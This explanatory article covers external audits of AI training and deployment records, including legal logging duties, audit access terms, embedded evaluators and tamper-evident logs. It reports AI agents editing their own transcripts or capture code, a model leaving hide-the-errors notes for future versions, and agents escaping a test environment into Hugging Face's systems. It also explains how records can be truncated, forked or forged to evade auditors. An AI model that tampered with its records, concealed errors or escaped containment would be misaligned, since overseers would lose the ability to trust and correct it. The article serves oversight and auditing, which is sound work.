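# Verifying AI training and deployment records by external audit

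## What the records are and what it means to verify them

AI developers keep records of how they trained each model and what it did once people began to use it. A record is any stored account of what happened, written by a person or a machine. A log is a record that software writes automatically, event by event, in time order. Regulators, company boards, courts and outside evaluators rarely watch a model train or work, so they rely on records. The company they are judging (the audited party) usually produced and stored those records and chose which ones to hand over. In an external audit, someone independent of that company tries to find out whether the records are complete, accurate and unaltered.

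### Records of training and of deployment

Training is a long computation in which software feeds data to the model in small batches and adjusts the model's weights after each batch. The weights are the numbers, often billions, that determine the model's output. A later stage usually adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores each attempt. Training then makes the behavior that earned a high score, or reward, more likely. In deployment, the finished model answers requests. Many models also work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a web browser or a command line.

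| Record | What it holds | Who relies on it, and for which decision |
|---|---|---|
| Data manifest | The data files in a training run, with sizes and hashes (short fingerprints) | Courts deciding copyright and privacy claims |
| Filter outputs | Which documents a filter kept or removed | Evaluators judging whether the developer took out dangerous or private material |
| Run settings | Model design, code version, training schedule, random seed | Auditors deciding whether they can repeat part of the run |
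| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights at intervals during training | Evaluators deciding which version to test |
| Loss curve | The model's prediction error, step by step | Engineers deciding whether to continue a run; auditors looking for gaps and jumps |
| Reward and grader records | Attempts at tasks, their scores, the grader's instructions | Safety evaluators judging which behaviour the training encouraged |
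| Requests and outputs | What users sent and what the model returned | Courts and complaints staff deciding what a user received |
| Tool calls | Each command an agent issued, and the result | Security investigators deciding which systems an agent touched |
| Agent transcripts | One agent's whole run: reasoning, actions, results | Evaluators judging whether the agent kept to its instructions |
| Monitor alerts | Cases that automatic monitoring flagged | Boards deciding whether safeguards work well enough to go on |
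| Incident entries | Staff accounts of something that went wrong | Regulators deciding whether to order a correction or a withdrawal |

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. For a model with 70 billion weights that take two bytes each, one checkpoint fills 140 gigabytes, so developers have a reason to delete most of their checkpoints.

People disagree about how much of this a developer should keep. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024), a chapter of a report by the US telecommunications agency, collected proposals from companies and associations. One respondent, Audit AI, put the minimum at whatever someone would need to retrain the model: the dataset, the model's design and settings, its starting weights, the training schedule and the random seed, which is the number that makes a run's random choices repeatable. That standard suits an auditor checking a training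 run but is of little use to a bank whose chatbot recommended the wrong mortgage.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) work through that invented case in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. The bank's investigators need to know which version of the model was answering customers at the time, which prompt templates and output settings it used, who had approved it, and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency change. They write that in many companies this information is scattered across experiment-tracking tools, software-release logs, configuration files and email threads, and that some of it was never recorded. They therefore want approvals and waivers kept in the same time-ordered trail as the technical events. Scattered records make it slower for an auditor to build a timeline, but records in separate systems, under separate staff, are also harder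 to falsify consistently.

### The path of one entry

Suppose an AI agent that tidies a company's file storage deletes a folder of invoices at 14:02 on 3 March. The deletion is the event. Even an event this simple can be hard to date. If the storage service keeps deleted folders in a recycle bin for a month, the company has to decide whether the deletion happened on 3 March or 3 April.

The next step is capture, in which a small program between the agent and its tools records the time, run number, command and result. If the agent had earlier written a script that contacts the storage service directly, the deletion would bypass this program and leave no entry.

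Other programs then mask personal data in the entry, convert times to one time zone and shorten long fields. If a rule cuts every command after 500 characters and the folder's name comes after that point, the entry will still show a deletion but not which folder was deleted.

The entry is stored in a database, possibly for months. An administrator with write access can change it, and a clean-up routine may delete it after six months, before anyone has asked about invoices.

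Selection begins when an auditor requests the records of all deletions that AI agents made in March. An employee writes a query for the tool named "delete", but the query misses a deletion that one agent made with a general command-line tool. The query results become the auditor's sampling frame, the list from which the auditor draws a sample. If the agents made 1,000 deletions in March and the query found 960, the auditor will not see the other 40, even after checking all 960.

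Records can be lost at the last step, when the company hands them to the auditor. An Excel worksheet holds at most 1,048,576 rows, so if the company exports 1.2 million entries to a single worksheet, about 151,000 do not fit. Whether anyone notices depends on the export software.

Training records go through the same stages. The event may be the model processing one batch of data. The captured entry may be a line with the step number and the loss, and the hand-over may be a chart in a report to the board.

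### Four properties, and how they come apart

Completeness means that every event that should be in the record is in it. Accuracy means that each entry matches what happened. A record has integrity if nobody has changed or removed an entry since it was written. Provenance is the known origin of an entry or a piece of data, together with everything that people and programs have done to it since.

A log can meet one of these standards and fail another. If the capture program missed 40 of the 1,000 deletions in March and nobody has touched the 960 entries it did write, the log is accurate and has full integrity but is missing 4% of the deletions. If the program caught all 1,000 but its clock ran an hour slow, the log is complete and intact, but every time in it is wrong. An administrator who later corrects those times in the database improves the log's accuracy but breaks its integrity. If an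 employee pieces together a spreadsheet of 1,000 true rows from two databases and some emails, the spreadsheet is accurate but has no usable provenance, because the auditor cannot trace any row back to a machine.

Integrity is the easiest of the four to test, because an auditor can use hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256 function. Changing one comma in the file produces an entirely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. An auditor who received a log's hash in March can compute it again in September, and if the two strings match, the log hasn't changed. The match is not evidence that the entries were true in March, because a false entry that nobody has altered also passes this test.

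Completeness is the hardest of these properties to define, because someone has to decide which events belong in the record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual rule is too narrow. Current logs concentrate on inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, while many serious failures come from how people and AI systems work together, such as when roles are unclear, delegation is careless or nobody exercises oversight. Ojewale and colleagues give a second hypothetical case, in which an AI assistant drafts doctors' notes and some patients receive late follow-up care. Investigators need to know how often doctors accepted a draft with hardly any edits, and a hospital could keep every draft and still be unable to answer. An auditor who reports that a log is complete therefore has to state which rule was used to judge completeness.

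### Three sources of falsehood

The most common cause of a false record is a fault in the data pipeline, the series of steps that collects and transforms data and delivers it to a log store or training run. These errors are unintentional and tend to follow a technical pattern. For example, entries may be lost when traffic peaks, when a field exceeds a certain length, or from one data centre on one afternoon. The company's engineers have nothing to gain from the fault and can usually help find it.

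A company that deliberately misreports controls every step from capturing the records to handing them over, so it can make them agree with one another. Its omissions will follow its interests rather than the load on its servers. It can mislead auditors without forging anything, by running a narrow query or by defining "incident" in a way that leaves out most incidents. But it has to work through people, who may refuse, resign or testify.

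Lastly, an AI system may alter records of its own conduct. What it can alter depends on its permissions. An agent that can write to the folder where its transcript is stored can edit the transcript, and an agent that writes software for its developer may be able to change the capture program. The company may then be as deceived as the auditor, so an executive's attestation (a signed statement that the logs are correct) can be honest and still provide very little evidence that they are.

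A missing entry looks the same in all three cases, so the auditor has to infer the cause from the pattern across many entries, the list of people and programs that had write access, and records that someone else holds. The question is practical, since altered transcripts turned up at OpenAI in 2026.

### What the law requires developers to log

The main legal duty to keep AI logs is in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and it covers high-risk systems. These are systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and systems that are part of products under the safety laws in Annex I. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting situations in which the system may present a risk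 or has undergone a substantial modification, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, which matches people's faces or other features against a database. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An operator can meet these requirements without keeping the inputs that led to no match, which an auditor would need to find out how often the system misses someone. Providers of all other high-risk systems decide for themselves which events are relevant. Article 12 also does not require logs to be protected against later changes.

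According to Flux Point Studios, a software vendor that publishes a guide to these rules, Article 19 requires providers to keep logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 18 requires them to keep technical documentation for ten years. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives deployers the same six-month minimum for logs under their control, unless other law provides otherwise. Articles 19 and 26 also require the period to suit the system's purpose, so some logs may have to be kept longer. Six months is short compared with some of the proposals that NTIA collected, which included three years after a system goes out of use, and seven. Because the duty covers only logs under a deployer's control, a deployer whose software supplier holds the logs may have nothing to keep, and Flux Point Studios points out that a system often outlives the contract with such a supplier.

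None of these duties applies yet. Annex III systems were to comply from 2 August 2026 and Annex I systems from 2 August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Its recitals blame late technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities. The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 12 and 19 alone, but it narrowed their reach in other ways:

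- A system that is on the market before the new date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Later units of the same type and model share the exemption. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit some duties, possibly including those in Articles 12 and 19, for AI in products whose own safety laws protect people equally well.
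- Industrial machinery largely leaves the Act, and the Commission has to write matching requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

An auditor could thus examine a high-risk hiring system in 2029 and find, quite lawfully, no Article 12 logs at all.

The AI Act covers training records even less thoroughly. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* guide for engineers connects Article 12 with experiment tracking and data versioning, since a provider may need to trace a fault back to the training data. That is sensible engineering, but the article does not mention training, and a provider could plausibly comply without keeping any loss curves. Article 53 covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. In the text from the Council of the European Union, it requires providers to write technical documentation that describes how they trained and tested the model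 and what their evaluations found, keep it current, and give it to the authorities on request. The Omnibus did not postpone this article. But the company writes this documentation itself, and Article 53 does not mention the logs and checkpoints behind it. Models under a free and open-source licence with public weights are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the details that Article 12 leaves open. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, is the first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which went out to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, the draft covers how to choose events through risk management, what to log for monitoring by providers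 and deployers, and the rules specific to biometric identification. It refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which sets out common logging capabilities and an information model for the entries. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft and that neither standard was finished. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* page gave 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European edition of the international text, which would leave providers of Annex III systems less than six months to build their logging around it.

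## Agreeing on scope and access

Few laws oblige an AI developer to open its records to outsiders, so an external auditor usually gets access through a contract with the developer. The contract names the systems, records and people that the auditor may examine, so signing it rules out some tests. The auditor therefore has to choose tests before negotiating the contract.

### What to settle before work starts

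A company will usually want to limit an audit to one model and a few weeks, so that it has fewer records to collect and exposes fewer secrets. But the cause of a failure may lie months earlier. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users. An auditor who can see only the finished model's records would miss this. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

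A contract that covers a single model also prevents the auditor from checking the company's total computing use. Suppose the company's chips can deliver 10 million chip-hours in a quarter and the model in the contract used 6 million. The auditor has no right to ask whether the other 4 million went to answering customers' requests or to an undisclosed training run.

The two sides also have to agree on whether the auditor can read the raw stores or only an extract that the company prepares. An extract holds only what the company's query found, like the 960 deletions in the earlier example. With read access to the whole store, the auditor could also search the command-line entries and would find the missing 40. Companies can reasonably object that a raw store is full of customers' private conversations. One compromise is for the auditor to write the query, watch an employee run it, and compute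 a hash of the result before anyone edits it. The auditor still relies on the company to run the query on the right store.

Whoever runs the queries also learns what the auditor is looking for. That does little harm with old logs if the auditor already holds their hashes, but it can ruin a test of a live model, because a company that knows the test questions can train the model on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for test environments that stop the company from watching or influencing the tests. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff on an early version, a pilot in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a similar arrangement, though only on small systems.

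An auditor needs the capture program's source code to work out which events the program skips. Re-execution means repeating part of a recorded training run to see whether it gives the recorded result. It requires the training code, the data, the settings and the checkpoints from the start and end of that part. If the contract withholds any of these, the auditor cannot run the test. Some contracts let the auditor send prompts to a checkpoint but not access the file. The auditor can then study how the checkpoint behaves, but cannot compute its hash to confirm that it is the file the company saved at that point in training.

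Staff can tell an auditor about records that appear on no list. Suppose a company names 40 log stores, and an engineer remembers a forty-first that her team set up during an outage. If managers choose whom the auditor meets, the auditor may never meet her and may check the 40 stores without learning that the list is incomplete. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar case for interviews in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". But interviews take engineers away from their work and can expose projects unrelated to the audit.

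The time on site limits how much an auditor can read. A team of six working for four months has roughly 4,100 hours, enough to read about 24,500 agent transcripts at ten minutes each if the team did nothing else. Suppose the company holds a million transcripts and ten of them show an agent editing its own log. A random sample of 24,500 has about a 22% chance of containing at least one of the ten. Auditors on a short visit therefore can't rely on finding rare events by hand, and have to ask a narrower question or use software for most of the reading.

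Who pays for an audit affects how much weight a reader should give a test that found nothing, though it doesn't rule out any test. An auditor who hopes for another contract next year has a reason to stop looking for problems. An auditor who works for free has to find funding elsewhere, and Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that even the lightest audit costs at least $300,000. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. For the deepest audits, they want someone other than the audited company to pay.

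Redaction doesn't affect the auditor's own tests, but it can prevent anyone else from checking them. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, needed OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve the text of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June (METR, 2026). A company with that power could block an unwelcome conclusion. A narrower clause would let the company remove only trade secrets and let the auditor tell readers where a removal weakened the evidence.

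The contract should also specify what happens when the company refuses a request. Brundage and colleagues propose quick, independent mediation. If the company still refuses without a good reason, they want the auditor to count the refusal against it (an "adverse inference"). They cite financial audit standards as a precedent.

### Four levels of assurance

How much access an auditor needs depends on what the audit has to rule out. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how confident the auditor can be in the result. They want auditors to judge a company's safety and security as a whole, so the levels cover far more than records, but each level requires certain records.

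At AAL-1, the auditor tests several versions of one system through an API, which lets outsiders use a model without holding its weights. The auditor also reads a few internal documents and otherwise relies on the company's written statements. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fits this description fairly well, since METR tested the model through an API and OpenAI answered a questionnaire.

AAL-2 adds samples of the training and testing logs, records of how the company divided its computing power, information on past incidents, and interviews in several departments. The auditor also repeats some of the company's evaluations. An AAL-3 audit lasts years, and the auditor can inspect the weights of every model and examine any system or decision. AAL-4 adds hardware attestation, unannounced inspections, and several audit teams working independently of one another.

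| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Most of what the company states | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed runs; sophisticated fraud |
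| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring or the hardware supply |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | That well-studied cryptography is sound | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch some honest errors and a good deal of carelessness, but Brundage and colleagues concede that these audits are less likely to catch fraud. The scheme doesn't easily handle an AI system that edits its own logs, because an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not deceiving anyone, and an honest company may not know that its records are false.

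They nevertheless recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, defined as systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their reasons are largely practical. Current assessments go no further than AAL-1. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways of protecting trade secrets. Deeper audits also cost more, and the extra confidence does not always justify the expense.

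In January 2026, the paper described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. At both levels, an auditor has to account for the company's use of computing power well enough to notice a hidden training run, which the paper describes as technically hard. AAL-4 also requires logs that reveal tampering anywhere in the company's infrastructure, and cryptographic software that has been mathematically proved correct. The paper projected that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon. Several contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and stand to gain from deeper access, although the paper also lists what each level cannot detect.

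### What METR asked for and what OpenAI granted

In October 2026 METR published a proposal for assessing alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes it as an attempt to outline how assessors could understand the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. METR wrote that assessors should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code and the company's simulation tools. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents and used Hugging Face as its example.

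Auditors with an employee's access can look for records themselves instead of testing only the files on an approved list. They can search the company's code to find where programs write logs, including stores that the company forgot to list or preferred not to.

For a while it looked as if companies would agree to this. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first organisations.

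METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It will set its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts in training and testing, and the output of OpenAI's monitoring for misbehaviour. In a footnote that thezvi quotes, OpenAI acknowledges that this is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. METR may well find gaps in the records of this run, but it cannot sample records from other runs. The two organisations have yet to agree on the scope of a second assessment, which would test the monitoring itself.

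Apollo's agreement covers more of the development process. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for subversion, where a model works against its own alignment or its developer's controls. The team will ask whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. According to UA.News, the records include relevant code and datasets, as well as reinforcement learning attempts with their rewards and any available reasoning. The team may also send prompts to intermediate checkpoints. All of this applies only to the claims, models and periods in the agreement.

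OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but has promised not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot easily check that promise, since it would have to read a withheld file to judge why OpenAI withheld it.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. WXPR reports that if anyone else contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer therefore could not report an altered log to Apollo without OpenAI's knowledge. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

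Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in some detail:

- The work lasts six weeks from early December 2026. OpenAI has to approve each embedded staff member and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
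- Staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and read selected evaluations, safety documents and many transcripts. They can request more, but OpenAI decides.
- Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and workspace.
- OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models.
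- OpenAI executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board handle disputes. The committee also receives the full report.

Because OpenAI chooses the evaluations, Transluce can find flaws in those it sees but cannot independently check whether others gave worse results. It will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined, so readers can judge whether the refusals suggest bad results. The ban on results about internal-only models is more serious for the public, because a model can cause harm inside a company long before its release.

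Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests some independence. Still, a firm that helps run a company's training is in a poor position to audit the records of that training.

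### How far the terms fall short, and why

Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and critics say the same of the whole programme. WXPR quotes Von Arx complaining that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack. This matters because an auditor could compare the official incident entry with messages that engineers wrote on the day of a failure, which are hard to tailor to a later account.

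thezvi also quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. They argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to keep things hidden. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had already promised far more. OpenAI's stated ground for the dismissals was apparently that the three had shared information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Their quarrel with the company is a reason for some caution about their account, but the dismissals may also discourage other employees from speaking frankly to assessors.

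OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told WXPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that the company also has security and intellectual property concerns. These are serious, since a leak of model weights or training methods could cost the company a great deal and help an attacker. They justify keeping weights on company machines, making assessors work on site and checking their backgrounds. But they are weaker grounds for letting OpenAI choose the interviewees, because assessors can sign confidentiality agreements and OpenAI could exclude particular secrets from an interview without excluding the person.

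The agreements fall somewhere between AAL-1 and AAL-2 on the scale of assurance levels. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the resources OpenAI lists include source code, training data and monitoring systems, which is more than AAL-1 requires. The list omits records of how OpenAI allocated its computing power, which an AAL-2 auditor would need. thezvi also points out that none of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

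In September, before it signed the terms of the pilot, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations might not achieve much if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. Apollo now calls the pilot a first step towards broader rights.

### Which powers are binding

No law required OpenAI to sign these agreements. The company linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it and other large technology companies signed in September 2026. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying it had agreed there to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit reported that month, so a signatory that gives its assessors little access faces no legal penalty under it.

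The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. MINT Research reports that, from 1 January 2028, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. These developers will then no longer be free to refuse an audit altogether. But because they commission the audits themselves, auditors who want repeat business will still have a reason to be lenient, and the published summaries may contain little of the evidence.

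The European Commission has the most direct power over records. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models. If these are not enough to judge whether a provider complies, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission cannot obtain logs that the provider never kept, and an auditor working for a customer or a company's board cannot use these powers.

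## Making later changes to the records visible

An auditor usually arrives months after the events in a log, and the company could have edited the log in the meantime. Comparing hashes of the same file taken at different times exposes edits only if the file has stopped growing. A busy log gains entries every second, so engineers build hashes into the log itself. A log is tamper-evident if changing, removing or reordering old entries leaves a mismatch that an outsider can find. This does not prevent tampering, and someone must check the log to detect it.

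### Hash chains

In a hash chain, every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose an agent lists the contents of a company's storage (entry 1), deletes the folder of invoices (entry 2) and empties the recycle bin (entry 3). The logging software hashes entry 1 and copies the result into entry 2. It then hashes entry 2, including the copied hash, and puts the result into entry 3. If an employee later changes "invoices" to "drafts" in entry 2, that entry's hash no longer matches the copy in entry 3. The employee can correct the copy, but this changes entry 3's hash, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 4.

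A forger who changes a record has to recompute every hash after it, which is easy for anyone with write access. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) built a small chained log and found that recording each entry took about 39 microseconds in a log of 100,000 entries. At that speed, a forger could rebuild the entire chain in about four seconds. Nakrani acknowledges that the chain alone does not protect against someone who controls the storage.

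An employee can also cut entries off the end of the chain. No later entry holds a copy of the last entry's hash, so removing the last ten entries leaves a shorter chain that passes every check. To detect this, an auditor must know from another source what the newest hash should be. Ojewale and colleagues, who use a chain in their own design, write that an auditor can replay it to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but the claim about truncation depends on the auditor knowing that hash.

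An outsider can close both gaps by keeping a copy of the newest hash. This 32-byte value depends on every earlier entry, so changing any of them later would produce a hash that doesn't match the outsider's copy.

### Merkle trees

A long chain is slow to check because an auditor confirming one entry against the newest hash has to recompute every link in between. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) replaced the chain with a form of Merkle tree. They estimate that with a chain, an auditor might need 800 megabytes of data to confirm a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million, whereas their tree needed 3 kilobytes.

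A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs. With eight entries, A is the hash of entry 1, B the hash of entry 2, and so on up to H. The software joins A and B and hashes the result to get AB. It does the same with the other pairs and carries on upwards until one hash, the root, remains:

```
                  root
             /            \
         ABCD              EFGH
        /    \            /    \
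      AB      CD        EF      GH
     /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
    A    B  C    D    E    F  G    H
```

Suppose the auditor holds the root and wants to check entry 3. The company sends the entry together with three hashes: D, AB and EFGH. The auditor then

1. hashes entry 3 to get C;
2. hashes C with D to get CD;
3. hashes AB with CD to get ABCD;
4. hashes ABCD with EFGH and compares the result with the root.

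If the company has altered entry 3, C changes, and so does every hash above it. The company can't make up a D, AB or EFGH to compensate, just as it can't construct a second file with a given hash. The three hashes form an inclusion proof, which shows that the entry is in the log that produced the root.

Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Twenty levels hold 2^20, or 1,048,576, entries, so an auditor can check one entry among a million with a proof of 20 hashes, which takes up 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

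The auditor also needs to know that the company has only added entries to the log since the last visit. Suppose the log had six entries then, and the auditor noted its root, the hash of ABCD with EF. The log now has eight entries, and the company sends ABCD, EF and GH, which together are called a consistency proof. The auditor hashes ABCD with EF, which must give the old root. Then the auditor hashes EF with GH to get EFGH, and ABCD with EFGH, which must give the new root. If both match, the first six entries have not changed, because the same ABCD and EF went into both roots. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) gives a formula for the length of the proof, by which a log of a million entries needs at most 21 hashes. It also puts one byte in front of each entry and a different byte in front of each pair before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes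 as an entry.

Inclusion proofs cover only the entries that the auditor receives, so an employee who runs a query for deletions could leave out some results. Crosby and Wallach address this by attaching attributes to the entries and summarising those attributes throughout the tree. If a summary shows that a branch contains deletions, the auditor can ask to see them, and the company can't falsify the summary without changing the root. But the method depends on correct labels. If the software labels a deletion made with a general command-line tool as "command", the summaries will miss it, as would a query for deletions.

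### Who holds the newest root

If the company keeps the root in its own database, an administrator can replace it along with the log, so someone outside the company has to hold it, such as an auditor, a regulator, a customer or a timestamping service. The root then serves as a commitment, a hash given to an outsider early so that the company can't later change the data unnoticed. The outsider can learn practically nothing about the entries from it, so trade secrets and customers' privacy are poor reasons for refusing to hand it over. An auditor whom the company appoints after an incident won't have received the earlier roots and has to rely on someone else having kept them.

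A root protects an entry only after the outsider receives the root. If the company sends a root every midnight, an employee who wants to alter the record of the 14:02 deletion has almost ten hours to do so.

More frequent roots shorten this window but can cost more. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, send their roots to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. If an agent performs one action per second, a root every 1,000 actions leaves a window of about 17 minutes, and a root every 100 actions leaves one of 100 seconds. They estimate that covering 100,000 actions at the shorter interval would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. Both figures depend on the fees and currency price they assumed.

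A blockchain is useful mainly when two parties in a dispute never agreed on who should hold the roots. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that simpler services may be better when the parties have chosen an auditor in advance. An auditor under contract could receive a root by email every minute at almost no cost.

### Catching a company that keeps two logs

A company can keep two versions of its log even when outsiders hold the roots. Suppose it made 1,000 deletions in March. It could send a customer the roots of a log that records all 1,000, and a regulator the roots of a log that records only 960. Both logs are internally valid, so the customer and the regulator would each receive correct proofs.

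If the company shows the regulator one log and another party a conflicting one, the two can detect this by comparing roots. Two different roots for the same number of entries cannot describe the same log. If the logs differ in length, the regulator can demand a consistency proof from the shorter to the longer, which the company will be unable to produce. Because the company signs each root, it can't easily claim that someone else forged one.

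Crosby and Wallach therefore want everyone who receives a root to pass it on to auditors immediately. At least one auditor must check each root, and at least one auditor must be incorruptible. Alternatively, the company can publish its roots where everyone sees the same ones.

Independent witnesses can make this comparison routine. Each witness remembers the last root it received and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. If outsiders accept a root only when three of five witnesses have signed it, a company with two logs would need at least one witness to sign both, because any two groups of three share a member. An honest witness would refuse, since no consistency proof connects the two logs. Witnesses need only the roots and the proofs, so they don't need to read customers' conversations.

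Certificate Transparency, the scheme Laurie and colleagues described, applies these ideas to website certificates. Browsers use a certificate to check that they have reached the real site, but a careless or dishonest issuer can give one to an impostor. Issuers submit certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. Browsers can reject certificates that lack such a promise. According to a draft standard at the IETF, which develops internet standards, browser policies often require promises from two or more logs.

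An unlogged certificate is therefore of little use to an impostor, and website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. AI logs lack both protections. If an agent deletes a company's invoices, the deletion takes effect whether or not anyone logs it, and the company usually can't search the developer's log.

Auditors should also read security claims closely. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves "non-equivocation", which there means only that two different logs cannot end in the same chain hash. Despite its name, this property does not prevent a company from showing each audience a different log with a different final hash.

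### What forward integrity adds

The newest entries remain exposed until the next root is published. Forward integrity protects entries that a machine wrote before an intruder took control of it, including those that no root covers yet. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described the idea in a 1997 technical report. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) described a method for logs on an untrusted machine that needs little computation. With this method, an attacker who captures the machine cannot read the earlier entries, and cannot alter or destroy them without being detected.

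The usual technique uses a secret key that changes after every entry. The auditor keeps a copy of the first key away from the machine. For each entry, the machine computes a short tag from the entry and the current key. It then puts the key through a function that nobody can practically reverse, uses the result as the next key and erases the old one. If an AI agent seizes the machine at 14:00, it finds only the current key. It can't work out the key from 13:59, so it can't produce a valid tag for an altered 13:59 entry. The auditor can compute every key from the first one and check all the tags.

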